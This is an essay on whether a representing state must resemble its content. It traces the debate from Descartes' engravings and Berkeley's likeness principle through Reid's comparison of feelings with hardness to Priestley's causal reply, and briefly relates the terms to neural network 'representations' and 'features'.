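# Does representation require resemblance between a representing state and its content?

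## The question and the theory of ideas behind it

In the philosophy of mind, representation is the relation between a state, such as the feeling a person has on pressing a hand against a table, and what that state is about, such as the hardness of the table. The feeling is a brief state of the person, yet it informs them about a property the wood had before anyone touched it. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about how it does this. One old answer is that the feeling resembles the hardness, much as a portrait resembles its sitter. A rival answer is that the feeling represents hardness because hard things regularly cause it and people use it to tell hard things from soft ones, and that resemblance plays no part. The dispute began over sensations and ideas and now extends to brain cells and artificial neural networks, whose internal states researchers describe as representing a place,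 a colour or a word.

### Vehicle, content and two kinds of resemblance

A representing state is called the vehicle, and what it represents is its content. For the printed word "table", the vehicle is a row of ink marks and the content is a kind of furniture. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that carries content, and ties content to the condition under which the vehicle represents accurately. For early modern writers, the vehicle was usually a mental item, but the distinction works the same way.

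A state that has a condition for accuracy can fail to meet it. It then misrepresents, representing something as being other than it is, as when a map shows a bridge that a flood has carried away. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan notes that the robust notion of representation allows for this possibility. Smoke, by contrast, carries information about fire, since anyone who sees it has less doubt about whether something is burning. But if a stage machine produces the smoke, an onlooker who concludes that there is a fire is mistaken, while the smoke does not misrepresent anything.

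Resemblance also comes in two forms. First-order resemblance is likeness by shared properties, as when a patch of red paint in a portrait stands for a red coat. Structural resemblance is a match between relations among vehicles and relations among the things they represent. The dots on a road map are nothing like towns, but one dot lies between two others just as one town lies between two others, and the distances keep their proportions. Many writers call this structural correspondence or second-order resemblance, and an exact definition has to state which relations must match. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in treating causal correlation and structural correspondence as the two most important ways in which one thing comes to carry information about another, with smoke as an example of the first and maps of the second.

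To say that representation requires resemblance is to say that resemblance is necessary for it. Words seem to be a counterexample, although a defender of likeness can reply that words get their meaning from thoughts and that thoughts are likenesses. Whether resemblance is sufficient is a separate question. Two chairs from the same factory are very alike, and neither represents the other. A third question is whether resemblance fixes which content a state has, given that it represents something. A portrait of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, so likeness seems to leave open which twin it represents. Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, similarly distinguishes what makes something a representation from what gives it its content. These two questions can have different answers. Perhaps nothing about a sheet of paper makes it a map until people use it as one, but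 once they do, the arrangement of the dots settles which dot stands for which town. Each of these questions can be asked about resemblance in properties or in structure, and an argument that rules out one kind may not rule out the other.

### Ideas as pictures

Thomas Reid (1710–1796), a Scottish philosopher, and Joseph Priestley (1733–1804), an English chemist and minister, came late to a long debate about "ideas". According to the theory of ideas, the mind perceives external things only through ideas within it. In *The Powers we have by means of our External senses*, the second of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid traced the theory from René Descartes through John Locke and George Berkeley to David Hume. He pointed out that Locke used "idea" for whatever is the immediate object of thought, and presumed that readers would grant that such things exist. On this theory,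 a person looking at the sun is directly aware of an idea of the sun, which exists only while the person is looking. The person knows only as much about the sun itself as they can gather from the idea.

Reid distinguished two senses of "idea". An idea can be an act of perceiving or thinking, and nobody doubts that such acts occur. It can also be the object of such an act, a mental thing that stands between the perceiver and the sun, and Reid wanted proof that anything of this sort exists. Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian, had argued in 1683 that the idea of an object is simply the perception of it. Reid admired the proposal but regretted that Arnauld then tried to reconcile it with the common doctrine. The distinction matters here because ideas in the second sense make resemblance seem indispensable. If people never perceive the sun directly, the mental object they do perceive must somehow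 represent it, and the obvious suggestion is that it does so by resembling the sun, as a picture would.

The university philosophy of Descartes's time included a view that Nolan, in *Descartes on "What We Call Color"*, labels the Scholastic "Resemblance Thesis". It held that colours, sounds and odours are real qualities of bodies, and that our perceptions of them resemble those qualities. Descartes attacked the use of resemblance in explaining the senses in his *Optics* (1637; *Œuvres de Descartes*, vol. 6). The philosophers he criticised supposed that objects send images of themselves to the brain, and required only that these images resemble the objects. He objected that they could not explain how objects form such images, how the sense organs receive them or how the nerves carry them. He thought they believed in these images only because a painting easily makes us think of what it depicts.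 He replied that many things besides images can excite thought, including signs and words, which in no way resemble what they signify.

Descartes then accepted his opponents' images for the sake of argument, but argued that even images need little resemblance to their objects. An image that resembled its object in every respect would be indistinguishable from it. An engraving is only a little ink on paper, yet it can show forests, towns, people, and even battles and storms. It brings to mind countless qualities of these things but resembles them only in shape, and only imperfectly, because the paper is flat. Under the rules of perspective, an oval often represents a circle better than another circle would, and a lozenge often represents a square better than another square would. So an engraving can be a better image because it resembles its object less.

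Descartes accepted that pictures form in the eye. To see one, he told readers to cut away the coats at the back of the eye of a freshly dead ox, cover the opening with thin paper or eggshell, and set the eye in a hole in the window of a dark room. The scene outside then appears on the covering in perspective. In the sixth discourse, he even allowed that this picture keeps some resemblance to the objects as it passes into the brain. But he denied that the resemblance produces perception, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain" (as translated in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*). A likeness is useful only to someone who can look at it, and an inner onlooker's seeing would also need explaining. Descartes held that movements in the nerves act on the soul directly, and that nature has ordained which movement gives which sensation. For example, a blow to the eye makes people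 see sparks in the dark, while the same force might make them hear a sound if applied to the ear, or feel pain if applied elsewhere on the body.

How much likeness had he given up? First-order resemblance, mostly. The engraved oval is not round, but a rule of perspective links each oval to a circle seen from a certain angle, and the rule carries over relations among the parts. Ben-Yami (2023), in *The Development of Descartes' Idea of Representation by Correspondence*, argues that Descartes was the first to explain perception by correspondence without resemblance, and that he took the idea from his mathematics. One of Ben-Yami's examples is an instrument that Descartes described around 1619 or 1620, two hinged arms with sliding rulers set at right angles to them. The rulers form a series of similar triangles, so that certain lengths measured from the hinge, *ab*, *ac*, *ad* and *ae*, always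 stand in a constant ratio:

*ab* : *ac* = *ac* : *ad* = *ad* : *ae*

If *ab* is 1 and *ac* is *x*, then *ad* is *x*² and *ae* is *x*³. Opening the arms until the gap between *c* and *e* measures 2 makes *x*³ equal to *x* + 2, so the length *ac*, about 1.52, solves the equation. Ratios among the lengths match ratios among the numbers, so someone can work on the lengths to learn about the numbers. This is structural resemblance in the sense set out above, although a brass arm is not like a number in any ordinary way.

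Words differ from engravings, since the letters of "forest" are not arranged as trees are. Ben-Yami holds that Descartes did not regard language as a medium of representation at all, and that he mentioned words at the start of an earlier work, *The World*, to make the narrower point that a cause need not resemble its effect. If this reading is right, only the engraving example shows how Descartes thought representation works, and an engraving keeps much of the structure of what it depicts.

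### How likeness came to threaten knowledge of matter

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke held that ideas of primary qualities, such as extension, figure, motion, solidity and number, resemble qualities that bodies really have. Ideas of secondary qualities, such as colours, sounds and tastes, resemble nothing in bodies; minute particles of a certain size, texture and motion produce them in us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* singles out the claim about primary qualities as the point on which Reid parted from Locke, since Reid found no such resemblance anywhere. Locke's scheme thus already used both causation and resemblance, which later writers would set against each other. A ball causes our idea of its redness without resembling it, whereas our idea of its roundness also shows what the ball is like in itself, because it resembles the ball's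 shape.

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley rejected the suggestion that ideas are copies of things outside the mind, arguing that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". First, he said that anyone who examines their own thoughts will find that they can conceive a likeness only between ideas. Second, he asked whether we can perceive the supposed originals. If we can, they are ideas, since he held that ideas are all we perceive. If we cannot, the copy theory makes a colour resemble something invisible and hardness resemble something nobody could touch, which he thought made no sense.

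Berkeley also tried to show that Locke had drawn the line between primary and secondary qualities in the wrong place. He said nobody can conceive a moving, extended body without giving it some colour or other secondary quality, so if colour exists only in the mind, extension must too. And philosophers who argued that heat is only in the mind, because the same body can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, ought to say the same of shape, which looks different from different positions. He admitted that this last argument does not so much prove that outward things lack extension as that the senses do not tell us which extension is the true one. He relied on his other arguments, including the principle about likeness, for the stronger conclusion.

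Put together, Locke's claim and Berkeley's principle lead step by step to trouble:

1. The mind directly perceives only its own ideas.
2. An idea shows what a body is like in itself only if it resembles some quality of the body.
3. An idea can resemble only another idea.
4. Bodies and their qualities, if they exist outside all minds, are not ideas.
5. Therefore no idea resembles any quality of such a body.
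6. Therefore no idea shows what such a body is like in itself.

This still leaves room for bodies of an unknown kind that cause our ideas. Berkeley then asked how anyone could know that such bodies exist. The senses supply only ideas, so we could know of bodies only by reasoning from ideas to their causes. But believers in matter admitted that the connection between bodies and ideas is not necessary, and dreams show that ideas can occur with no matching body present. Berkeley imagined a mind in a world without bodies that receives exactly the sensations you receive, in the same order and just as vivid. That mind would have every reason you have to believe in bodies. Berkeley himself concluded that matter, understood as an unperceiving thing with shape and motion, is a contradiction. But even the weaker conclusion, that we could not know matter exists, is a problem for anyone who starts from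 Locke's theory of ideas.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and Berkeley's defence of that step works best against resemblance that consists in shared properties. A colour can hardly share its colour with something that has none. But the order of a series of ideas might still match the order of a series of unperceived things, since such a match needs no common quality, as Descartes' instrument shows. Berkeley held that number too is a product of the mind, and he might have replied that order is as well. That reply would need an argument about relations, which his remark about invisible colours does not provide.

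Hume accepted that one mental item can be like another, and built his account of thought on that likeness. *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), divides perceptions into impressions, the lively perceptions of sensation and emotion, and ideas, the faint images of these in thinking. An idea of red formed in the dark differs from the impression of red in sunshine only in degree. Complex ideas need not copy impressions. Hume could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, and although he had seen Paris, he could not form an idea of all its streets in their true proportions. But he claimed that every simple idea comes from a simple impression and exactly represents it. His evidence was that the two always go together, that the impression comes first, and that people who lack the impression also lack the idea. For example, someone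 born blind has no ideas of colour, and someone who has never tasted pineapple has no accurate idea of its taste.

For Hume, a simple idea both resembles an impression and is caused by it. He also described a case in which an idea would have the resemblance without the cause. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. When he sees the others arranged from deepest to lightest, he notices a wider jump where the missing shade belongs. Hume thought the man could form an idea of that shade unaided, though he had never had an impression of it. Hume dismissed the exception as too singular to change his rule, but it matters more to the question of resemblance than he allowed, because the man is guided to the missing shade by its place among its neighbours.

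None of this restored the external world. According to Reid, Berkeley used the theory of ideas to eliminate matter but not minds, and Hume then eliminated minds too, leaving only impressions and ideas. Ideas, which philosophers had introduced to explain perception, had replaced both the perceiver and the object. Reid avoided this result by denying that ideas stand between the mind and bodies, and by treating sensations as signs that signify things without resembling them. Priestley thought a causal connection between bodies and ideas was enough, which in effect relaxes the requirement of likeness in the second step. Someone who wants to keep that requirement can instead reject Berkeley's principle and look for the resemblance in structure.

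### The same words in machine learning

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a sentence turned into numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. The simplest kind of layer computes *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*). It multiplies the incoming numbers *x* by its weights *W*, adds further adjustable values *b*, and applies a simple non-linear rule *f*, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The resulting list of numbers, *h*, is the layer's activation for that input and becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, for example a score for "dog" or a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program compares the network's output with a target, calculates how a small change in each weight would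 affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, over a great many examples. In ordinary training, nobody specifies what any particular number in an inner layer should stand for.

Engineers routinely call these activations representations. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) say the term usually means an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. They cite a well-known 2015 article by Yann LeCun and colleagues, which defines deep learning as learning representations at several levels, each slightly more abstract than the one below. Landau and Keren find this usage productive for engineering, but contrast it with the philosophical notion, which usually requires more than that a state tracks some feature of the world. Yetman is more critical, repeating the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that almost any causal intermediary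 between a network's input and its output now counts as a representation. Used this loosely, the word picks out at most a vehicle, leaving open whether the activation has content and whether it could ever be wrong.

The word "feature" causes a similar confusion. Yetman, drawing on work by Williams and colleagues, notes that people in machine learning sometimes use it for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. A researcher who reports a "dog feature" in a layer may mean a pattern of numbers inside the network or the property of being a dog. It makes sense to ask whether the pattern resembles anything about dogs, but not whether the property does, because the property is what the pattern would have to resemble.

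## Reid's comparison of sensations with the qualities of bodies

Reid's case against resemblance starts from a comparison. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), he asked readers to attend to a sensation, then to the quality of a body that the sensation makes them aware of, and to compare the two. Most of his examples come from touch, because he thought philosophers had hardly noticed the sensations of touch. Sneath's *The Philosophy of Reid* (1892) reprints the book with notes by the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton.

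### The table, the pillar and the sword

Reid used "hardness" to mean a property of bodies. A body is hard when its parts stick together so firmly that its shape is difficult to change. A person can find the corresponding sensation by pressing a hand against a table and attending only to the feeling, not to the table. Reid warned that this is difficult. The feeling has no name in any language, and people's attention moves at once from it to the table's hardness, much as fluent speakers attend to the meaning of words rather than their sounds.

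In Reid's example, if a man runs his head violently against a stone pillar, the pain takes up all his attention, and nobody supposes that anything in the stone resembles it. If he leans his head gently on the pillar, he will say that he feels hardness in the stone and nothing in his head. Reid argued that the man has a sensation in both cases, but overlooks the gentle one because it serves only as a sign of something in the stone. Since the feeling of pressure becomes a kind of pain when it is strong enough, Reid had some reason to treat the faint and violent feelings as the same sort of thing.

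Reid then listed the differences between the feeling and the hardness. The feeling can exist only in a being that feels, and only while that being feels it. The hardness was in the table before the hand touched it and remains there afterwards. The feeling "implies no kind of extension, nor parts, nor cohesion", while hardness implies all of these (extension is the property of taking up space). In the *Inquiry* he said the two were as unlike as pain and the point of a sword, or a toothache and a triangle. The sword comparison is apt because the point causes the pain and the pain alerts the victim to the blade, yet nobody thinks the pain resembles the blade.

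Reid also noticed that one feeling can signal several qualities. When he grasped a ball, a single, very simple feeling made him aware that the ball was hard, had a shape and took up space. It is difficult to see how one simple feeling could resemble three such different qualities. In a later passage, quoted in *Thomas Reid on Linguistics and Philosophy of Language* (Lavallee and Stainton, 2025), he wrote of an ivory ball, "The sensation is neither round nor hard".

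### A man who has lost every notion of space

Reid's thought experiment addresses a reply that a defender of the theory of ideas could make, that the notion of extension builds up from many touches rather than one. He imagined a blind man who has lost, "by some strange distemper", every notion he ever acquired by touch, including the notion that he has a body, but who can still feel and reason. Reid made him blind to leave sight out of the inquiry, and he thought this was fair because blind people have the same notions of shape as everyone else. Nicholas Saunderson, a blind mathematician, understood cones and spheres as well as Newton did. Reid asked whether the man could recover the lost notions by reasoning from new sensations. In the first four stages of the experiment, the man's body stays fixed in one place.

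1. A pin pricks him. He feels pain and may suppose that something caused it, but gout could hurt in the same way. Nothing in the pain tells him whether the cause is a body or a spirit, or whether it has a shape. Even a vivid sensation, Reid concluded, gives him no notion of the pin.
2. A blunt object presses on him with growing force until it bruises him. He now has a series of feelings that increase in strength. A tumour pressing from inside could produce the same series, so growing pressure does not give him the notion of an outside body either.
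3. The object touches a larger or smaller part of his skin. Two hands placed at the ends of an object reveal its length only to someone who knows how far apart the hands are, and this man does not know that he has hands. Reid's point is that the area of contact can measure a body only for someone who already has a notion of size.
4. Something slides across his hands or face. This gives him a new feeling, and perhaps a succession of feelings, but so does colic. People can also feel blood moving violently through their vessels, and Reid thought that nobody could first learn what motion is from that.
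5. He makes an instinctive effort to move his head or hand, but an obstacle or palsy prevents any movement. This stage tests whether effort alone could supply the notion of space, and Reid answered that it could not.
6. He moves a limb by instinct, and feels his joints bend and his muscles swell. The heart and lungs also move by the contraction of muscles, yet their motions give nobody a conception of space. Reid concluded that the feelings of real movement fail as well.

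Buras (2018), in *Thomas Reid's Common Sense Philosophy of Mind*, explains the experiment using Reid's distinction between relative and direct conceptions. A relative conception picks something out by its relation to something else, such as "whatever is causing this pain". A direct conception presents a thing as it is in itself, as when someone thinks of hardness as the cohesion of a body's parts. The blind man can form relative conceptions at every stage, and they grow more elaborate as his sensations do. By the second stage he can think of "the cause of a feeling that grew stronger". But he never forms a direct conception of a body, because every description available to him mentions his own feelings.

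At several stages, Reid's evidence is that he cannot conceive how the notion would arise. He called its supposed origin in the last stage "altogether mysterious and unintelligible", but this could reflect a limit of his imagination. He also supplied the sensations more or less one kind at a time. The philosopher Ryan Nichols objected that Reid had ignored a richer case from the *Treatise on the Sensations* (1754) by the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac. Condillac imagined a statue that comes to life with no ideas and receives sensations through one sense after another. When it touches its own chest, it feels solidity in the hand and in the chest at once, as two things that exclude each other. It then slides its hand along and discovers one continuous body. When it touches something else, it feels solidity only in the hand, so it learns that other things exist.

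Grandi, in *Reid and Condillac on Sensation and Perception*, defends Reid by examining the sensations Condillac gave his statue. Condillac required that the sensation representing a continuous object itself be a continuum of adjacent extended sensations. If so, the statue's sensations are already spread out in space, and it can learn about extension because they resemble extended things. Reid denied that sensations are extended.

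Grandi also describes an early manuscript in which Reid considered a moving hand. Suppose that a man learns the distance from his head to his feet by moving his hand from one to the other. He would have to calculate

distance = velocity × time,

so he would need a notion of velocity before he had one of distance. Reid found this very hard to believe, since velocity seems to presuppose space. In the same manuscript, a blind man passes his hand over his face. He has feelings of effort, feelings in his muscles and joints, and answering feelings in the face itself. Reid tried to put all these together in thought and found that they did not have "the least Resemblance to my Idea of a Face". Nichols asked why Condillac should need any such resemblance. Grandi replies that sensations might well give rise to unlike notions if nature has made the mind respond to them in that way, which was Reid's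 own view. The experiment asks what reasoning could get out of the sensations without such help.

That reply answers Condillac, but it assumes that reasoning can get from sensations only what is like them. A reasoner can also notice regularities among sensations. The blind man might find that one series of efforts always undoes the feelings produced by another, or that two different series end in the same feeling. Reid did not show that such regularities could never lead to a notion of space.

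### The decisive test

Reid challenged his opponents with what he called an *experimentum crucis*, a test that decides between rival theories. If they could show that extension, shape or motion was an idea of sensation (Locke's term for an idea that comes through the senses), or that any of the three had "the least resemblance to any sensation", he would give up his defence of the material world. If they could not, he said, the theory of ideas was "a rope of sand".

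The argument behind the challenge has five steps:

1. If the theory of ideas is true, people can conceive a quality only if it resembles some sensation, some operation of the mind, or an idea copied from these.
2. People conceive hardness and extension.
3. Hardness and extension resemble no sensation and no operation of the mind.
4. They therefore resemble no idea copied from these either, since a copy is like its original.
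5. So the theory of ideas is false.

Berkeley's principle that only an idea can be like an idea supports the third premise. He also accepted the first, so he concluded that people have no conception of unthinking matter. Reid praised Berkeley for making the unlikeness evident, but complained in the *Inquiry* that Berkeley had never tried to prove the first premise. Reid thought it wrong to "argue from a hypothesis against facts", and he believed anyone who reflects can recognize the fact that people have a clear notion of hardness.

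Buras reads Reid's test as a counterexample to Hume's rule that every simple idea copies an impression. One exception would refute the rule, and Hume had invited critics to produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reid adds that Hume's support for the rule was inductive. Inductive support cannot outweigh a clear exception, so the dispute depends on whether the idea of extension is one. An opponent can still say that when people think of extension, they are only thinking of colours and feelings in a certain arrangement. This denies that they have the notion Reid described, and he could answer only by asking them to examine their thoughts again.

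### What introspection can compare

Reid held that a sensation "can be nothing more than we feel it to be", and that people who learn to attend to their sensations "may know them perfectly" (both quoted by Lucas Thorpe in a chapter of Copenhaver and Buras's *Thomas Reid on Mind, Knowledge, and Value*). But in the opening chapter of the *Inquiry* (in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, *An Inquiry into the Human Mind*, 2005), he admitted that most people find it next to impossible to attend to the workings of their own minds. A philosopher can inspect only one mind, whereas an anatomist can dissect many bodies, and by the time anyone is old enough to reflect, habit has mixed the mind's original notions together. Reid later compared the sensation and the quality to the two colours of a ball, which are easy to tell apart when it turns slowly but blend when it spins fast.

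A more basic difficulty is that introspection gives access to the feeling but not to the table. Reid was comparing his notion of the feeling with his conception of hardness, as he made clear when he wrote that he had "as clear a conception" of extension and hardness as of the point of a sword. This comparison can show that the feeling is unlike hardness as people conceive it, but it shows that the feeling is unlike the table's actual hardness only if the conception is accurate. Reid thought it was, because he started from the assumption that the senses are generally reliable. The weaker conclusion is enough to oppose the theory of ideas, because that theory concerns what people can conceive.

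The differences Reid listed also prove less than he claimed. As Descartes noted, an engraving can resemble a forest in shape while differing from it in almost everything else. If a feeling has some properties that hardness lacks, that proves only that they are two things. To prove that they have no resemblance at all, Reid would have to show that they share no property, and he noticed one that they do share. "Both, indeed, admit of degrees", he wrote, before pointing out that even extreme hardness involves no pain.

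This admission matters for structural resemblance. If someone pressed a finger with equal force on wax, wood and steel, and the harder material always gave the stronger feeling, the order of the feelings would match the order of the hardnesses, although no feeling was hard. Nobody could discover or rule out such a match by inspecting one feeling. They would have to compare several feelings with one another and several bodies with one another, and see whether the two orders agreed. Reid reported in the *Inquiry* that he had examined his sensations "one by one". He also said that no combination of feelings could ever resemble space or motion. But in the case of the face, where he described a combination in detail, he asked whether the whole collection was like a face, not whether neighbouring parts of the face produced neighbouring feelings in the series.

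Reid's treatment of sight shows that he understood this sort of match. He held that there is "certainly a resemblance, and a necessary connection" between a body's visible figure, the outline it presents to the eye, and its real figure. As with Descartes' ovals, geometry determines which ellipse a round plate presents when seen at an angle. A blind mathematician could work it out by projecting the plate's outline onto the inside of a hollow sphere with the eye at its centre. A body's real figure is the position of its parts relative to one another, and its visible figure is their position relative to the eye. The projection therefore maps one set of relations onto the other, which makes the resemblance structural in the sense used here.

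Reid was consistent, because he did not count visible figure as a sensation. The Stanford entry describes visible figure as a relation between a body and the perceiver's eye. In a passage that Thorpe quotes, Reid suggested that people may perceive it without any sensation between the impression on the eye and the perception. But he accepted a resemblance that depends on a rule of projection, and he never tested the sensations of touch for a similar rule. His comparison is strong evidence against first-order resemblance between feelings and hardness, but it leaves open whether they resemble each other structurally.

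### Signs that do not resemble what they signify

Reid argued that people come to think of hardness through a feeling of touch, which is a natural sign of it. In his view, the feeling does not resemble hardness, nobody can infer hardness from it, and the two have no necessary connection as far as anyone can see. He compared the feeling to the word "gold", which makes people think of a metal although it is nothing like the metal and another word would have done as well. Habit links the word to the metal, but the mind's original constitution links the feeling to hardness. Reid thought that smells or sounds could have indicated hardness if God had made people differently.

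He sorted natural signs into three classes according to how people come to understand them:

- Signs that people learn from experience. Reid placed all of mechanics, astronomy and medicine here, since these sciences discover which events regularly go together. A child who learns that flames burn has learned a sign of this class.
- Signs that people understand without experience or reasoning, such as facial expressions. An angry face can frighten an infant. Lavallee and Stainton explain why Reid thought experience could not teach this. A child can both see a flame and feel the burn, but can see only the face and never the anger.
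- Signs that give people a notion they never had before, together with a belief that the thing exists. They do this "by a natural kind of magic". The feeling that signals hardness belongs here, and so do sensations generally, in so far as having them makes people aware of a mind that has them.

Reid called the relation between such a sign and what it signifies "suggestion". Buras compares it with a bodily reflex. People can pull a hand away at will as well as by reflex, but only a reflex can narrow their pupils. Likewise, Reid thought people would have no notion of hardness if certain feelings did not trigger it. He followed the general rule that when two things always go together and no known law explains why, one should treat the connection as a law of nature or as a consequence of one not yet discovered.

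The theory also gave Reid a new way to separate primary from secondary qualities. Locke had used resemblance to draw the distinction, but Reid thought the feelings of heat and pressure were equally unlike their causes. He distinguished the qualities by how much the conception resulting from each feeling reveals about its cause. The feeling of heat suggests only an unknown something in the fire that causes the feeling, while the feeling of pressure suggests the cohesion of a body's parts, which people understand clearly.

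Reid described when the notion of hardness arises, but said that in speaking of suggestion, "I mean not to explain the manner of their connection". In his notes in Sneath's edition, Hamilton points out that Reid took the doctrine of natural signs largely from Berkeley, who rejected matter. Hamilton also argues that Reid's test defeats only an idealism that treats ideas as separate objects in the mind. If the notion of extension comes from the mind's own constitution, then an idealist such as Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who derived the world of experience from the activity of the self, could welcome the result. Reid had already replied that the belief in outside bodies is as natural as the notion of them, and that if people are deceived in it, their maker has deceived them. This reply supports the belief, but it does not explain why the notion that a feeling triggers is of hardness rather than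 something else.

Reid did not think that question had a further answer. According to the Stanford entry, he treated the mind's power to conceive particular things as basic, and thought it could not be built out of states that are not already about anything. Grandi likewise says that, for Reid, sensations are not about anything, and only the perceptions that follow them are. So if a man has the usual feeling when no hard body is there, his perception misrepresents, while the feeling is merely a sign that has occurred without the thing it usually accompanies. The perception is the state with content, and so it is the vehicle in the strict sense.

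### Whether Reid himself demanded resemblance

Scholars disagree about whether Reid himself accepted the demand for resemblance that he was attacking. Tapper, in *The Beginnings of Priestley's Materialism*, holds that Reid assumed throughout the *Inquiry* that ideas must resemble objects to represent them, and sums up Reid's argument as "no representation without resemblance". Reid's wording gives this reading some support. He wrote that colour is "not represented to the mind by an idea or sensation that resembles it", and is instead "suggested" by something unlike it. He seems here to reserve "represent" for likenesses and to use "suggest" for his own signs.

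But when Reid discussed the demand for resemblance directly, he attributed it to others. He said in the *Inquiry* that both sides in the debate over matter had assumed that a material world must be the image of our sensations. The view that people can conceive only what resembles something in their minds was, he wrote, "neither self-evident, nor hath it been clearly proved", and he traced it to a picture of the mind as a mirror. Wolterstorff (2000), in *The Attack Continues*, similarly finds the model of reflected images among the theorists Reid opposed. Shrock (2021), in *A Historical Objection*, explains that these theorists took resemblance to make an idea both informative about an object and an idea of that object, so they could not drop resemblance without finding another way to explain both.

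In his *Philosophical Orations*, which the Stanford entry quotes, Reid also supposed that ideas stand for things as written words do, without resembling them. He objected that a book means nothing to someone who has never heard of letters, and asked who would interpret our ideas for us. His objection concerns interpretation, whereas someone who believed that all representation requires likeness would have rejected the supposition on that ground. This suggests that Reid knew representation could take more than one form.

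The second reading therefore fits the texts better, but Tapper is right about ideas in particular, which are the subject of his own statement. Reid did think that ideas, as his opponents described them, would have to be images. If he also used "represent" to mean "depict", then his remark about colour means only that sensations are not pictures. Either way, the decisive test counts against a theory that posits mental objects and requires them to resemble what they represent. A philosopher who keeps the mental objects, but holds that they stand for whatever regularly causes them, can accept every comparison Reid made and reject his first premise as a description of the theory. Priestley did this ten years later.

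## Priestley's reply that a causal connection is enough

In *An Examination of Dr. Reid's Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1774), Priestley replied to Reid, James Beattie and James Oswald, three Scots who appealed to common sense against Hume. He defended a version of Locke's theory of ideas. On this theory, objects act on the sense organs, which act on the nerves and brain, producing a sensation or idea through which the person learns about the object. Priestley agreed with Reid that these sensations and ideas do not resemble the objects, but he thought the theory did not need resemblance because a regular causal connection was enough.

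### Ideas as effects

Priestley said that philosophers who called ideas "images" of things were speaking figuratively, and that Reid had taken them literally. In a passage that Tapper quotes, Priestley denied that they ever meant that "the actual shapes of things were delineated on the brain". He said they meant only that the organs and nerves carry impressions of some kind to the mind, and that these impressions have "a real and necessary, though at present an unknown connexion" with the sensations that follow.

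This is doubtful as a report of what earlier philosophers meant. Locke had said that ideas of shape and motion resemble the shapes and motions of bodies, and Descartes' opponents had believed in images that travel from objects to the brain. Priestley was revising the theory of ideas, and Reid's decisive test did not apply to the revised theory.

Priestley could not explain how objects, organs and the brain are connected to sensations, but he took their regular correspondence as evidence that they are. He wrote that he knew the eye is the instrument of vision "because without it nothing can be seen". He was equally sure that perception needs the brain, because when the brain is disordered, thinking either stops or suffers in proportion. An anatomist can collect evidence like this without a theory of how a brain affects a mind. Priestley thought that anyone who rejected it because the mechanism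 was unknown could "deny every principle in nature" on the same grounds.

He treated the existence of bodies in a similar way. If people are directly aware only of ideas, they have to infer that bodies exist, and Berkeley had argued that no such inference could succeed. Priestley replied that the inference could fall short of proof as long as an external world was "the easiest hypothesis for explaining the origin of our ideas", and he did not claim that it was as certain as two and two making four. Mills (2009), in *Joseph Priestley and the Intellectual Culture of Rational Dissent, 1752-1796*, notes that Priestley even considered Berkeley's alternative, in which God gives people their ideas directly, to be philosophically tenable. Priestley objected that it required a multitude of divine interventions, whereas bodies could produce the same ideas through general laws. Berkeley would not have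 accepted that description, because he held that God produces ideas by fixed rules.

### The plucked string

Priestley traced Reid's errors to six fallacies. The first two on his list concern resemblance and proof:

1. Reid sees no resemblance between objects and ideas, so he concludes that objects cannot produce ideas.
2. Reid sees no necessary connection between sensations and their objects, so he cannot use ideas to prove that objects exist. He therefore rejects ideas altogether and falls back on "arbitrary instincts".

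Priestley replied that the stroke of a plectrum plainly causes a string's sound, though the two are nothing alike. Anyone who denies that objects cause ideas, on the ground that they are unlike, would also have to deny that the stroke causes the sound.

Priestley repeated that a good hypothesis was enough without proof, and he attacked what Reid had put in place of ideas. Reid held that a certain feeling makes people think of hardness because nature has built the mind that way. Priestley objected that explanations of this sort need a separate instinct for each case. According to Mills, he collected the "instinctive principles" in Reid's *Inquiry* into a list to make them look arbitrary. Priestley preferred to explain complex ideas by association, the process by which ideas that often occur together come to bring one another to mind.

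Politics partly explains Priestley's tone. He was a Dissenter, a Protestant outside the Church of England. He feared that if a strong natural conviction could settle a question, Catholics would appeal to such convictions to support their doctrines, and politicians would do the same to support absolute obedience to rulers. Wood (1985), in *Thomas Reid's Critique of Joseph Priestley*, argues that this fear was Priestley's main reason for writing when he did.

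### Hartley's vibrations

Priestley thought the comparison with a string might be almost literally true. David Hartley, an English physician, had proposed that objects set the nerves vibrating, that the vibrations travel to the brain, and that sensations and ideas correspond to vibrations there. If the nerves and brain vibrate, Priestley wrote, sensations and ideas could themselves be vibrations. Only the mind's power "to perceive, or be affected by, those vibrations" would remain unknown. Locke had suggested that God could give matter the power of thought. If so, the brain itself might also have the power to perceive the vibrations.

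The following year, Priestley published *Hartley's Theory of the Human Mind* (1775), an abridged edition of Hartley's book with his own introductory essays. In it he compared vibrations with an older picture of ideas as characters written on a tablet. The tablet could explain why some ideas go deeper or last longer than others, but not association or anything else that the mind does with its ideas. Vibrations seemed more promising, since Hartley supposed that vibrations that often occur together come to set one another off. To suggest how the brain might retain anything, Priestley pointed out that a bow does not return to exactly its old shape after being bent. The brain might likewise keep a tendency left by an earlier vibration. Such a tendency is not a picture of its cause, so this was a physical model of memory without stored likenesses.

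Reid had already rejected the theory of vibrating nerves in the *Inquiry*. In a passage Wood quotes, he asked how images of sounds, tastes and colours could be "made out of the vibrations of musical chords". This is a good objection to anyone who needs images in the brain, but Priestley did not need them. He did need at least as many different vibrations as people have different ideas, which is already a modest requirement about structure.

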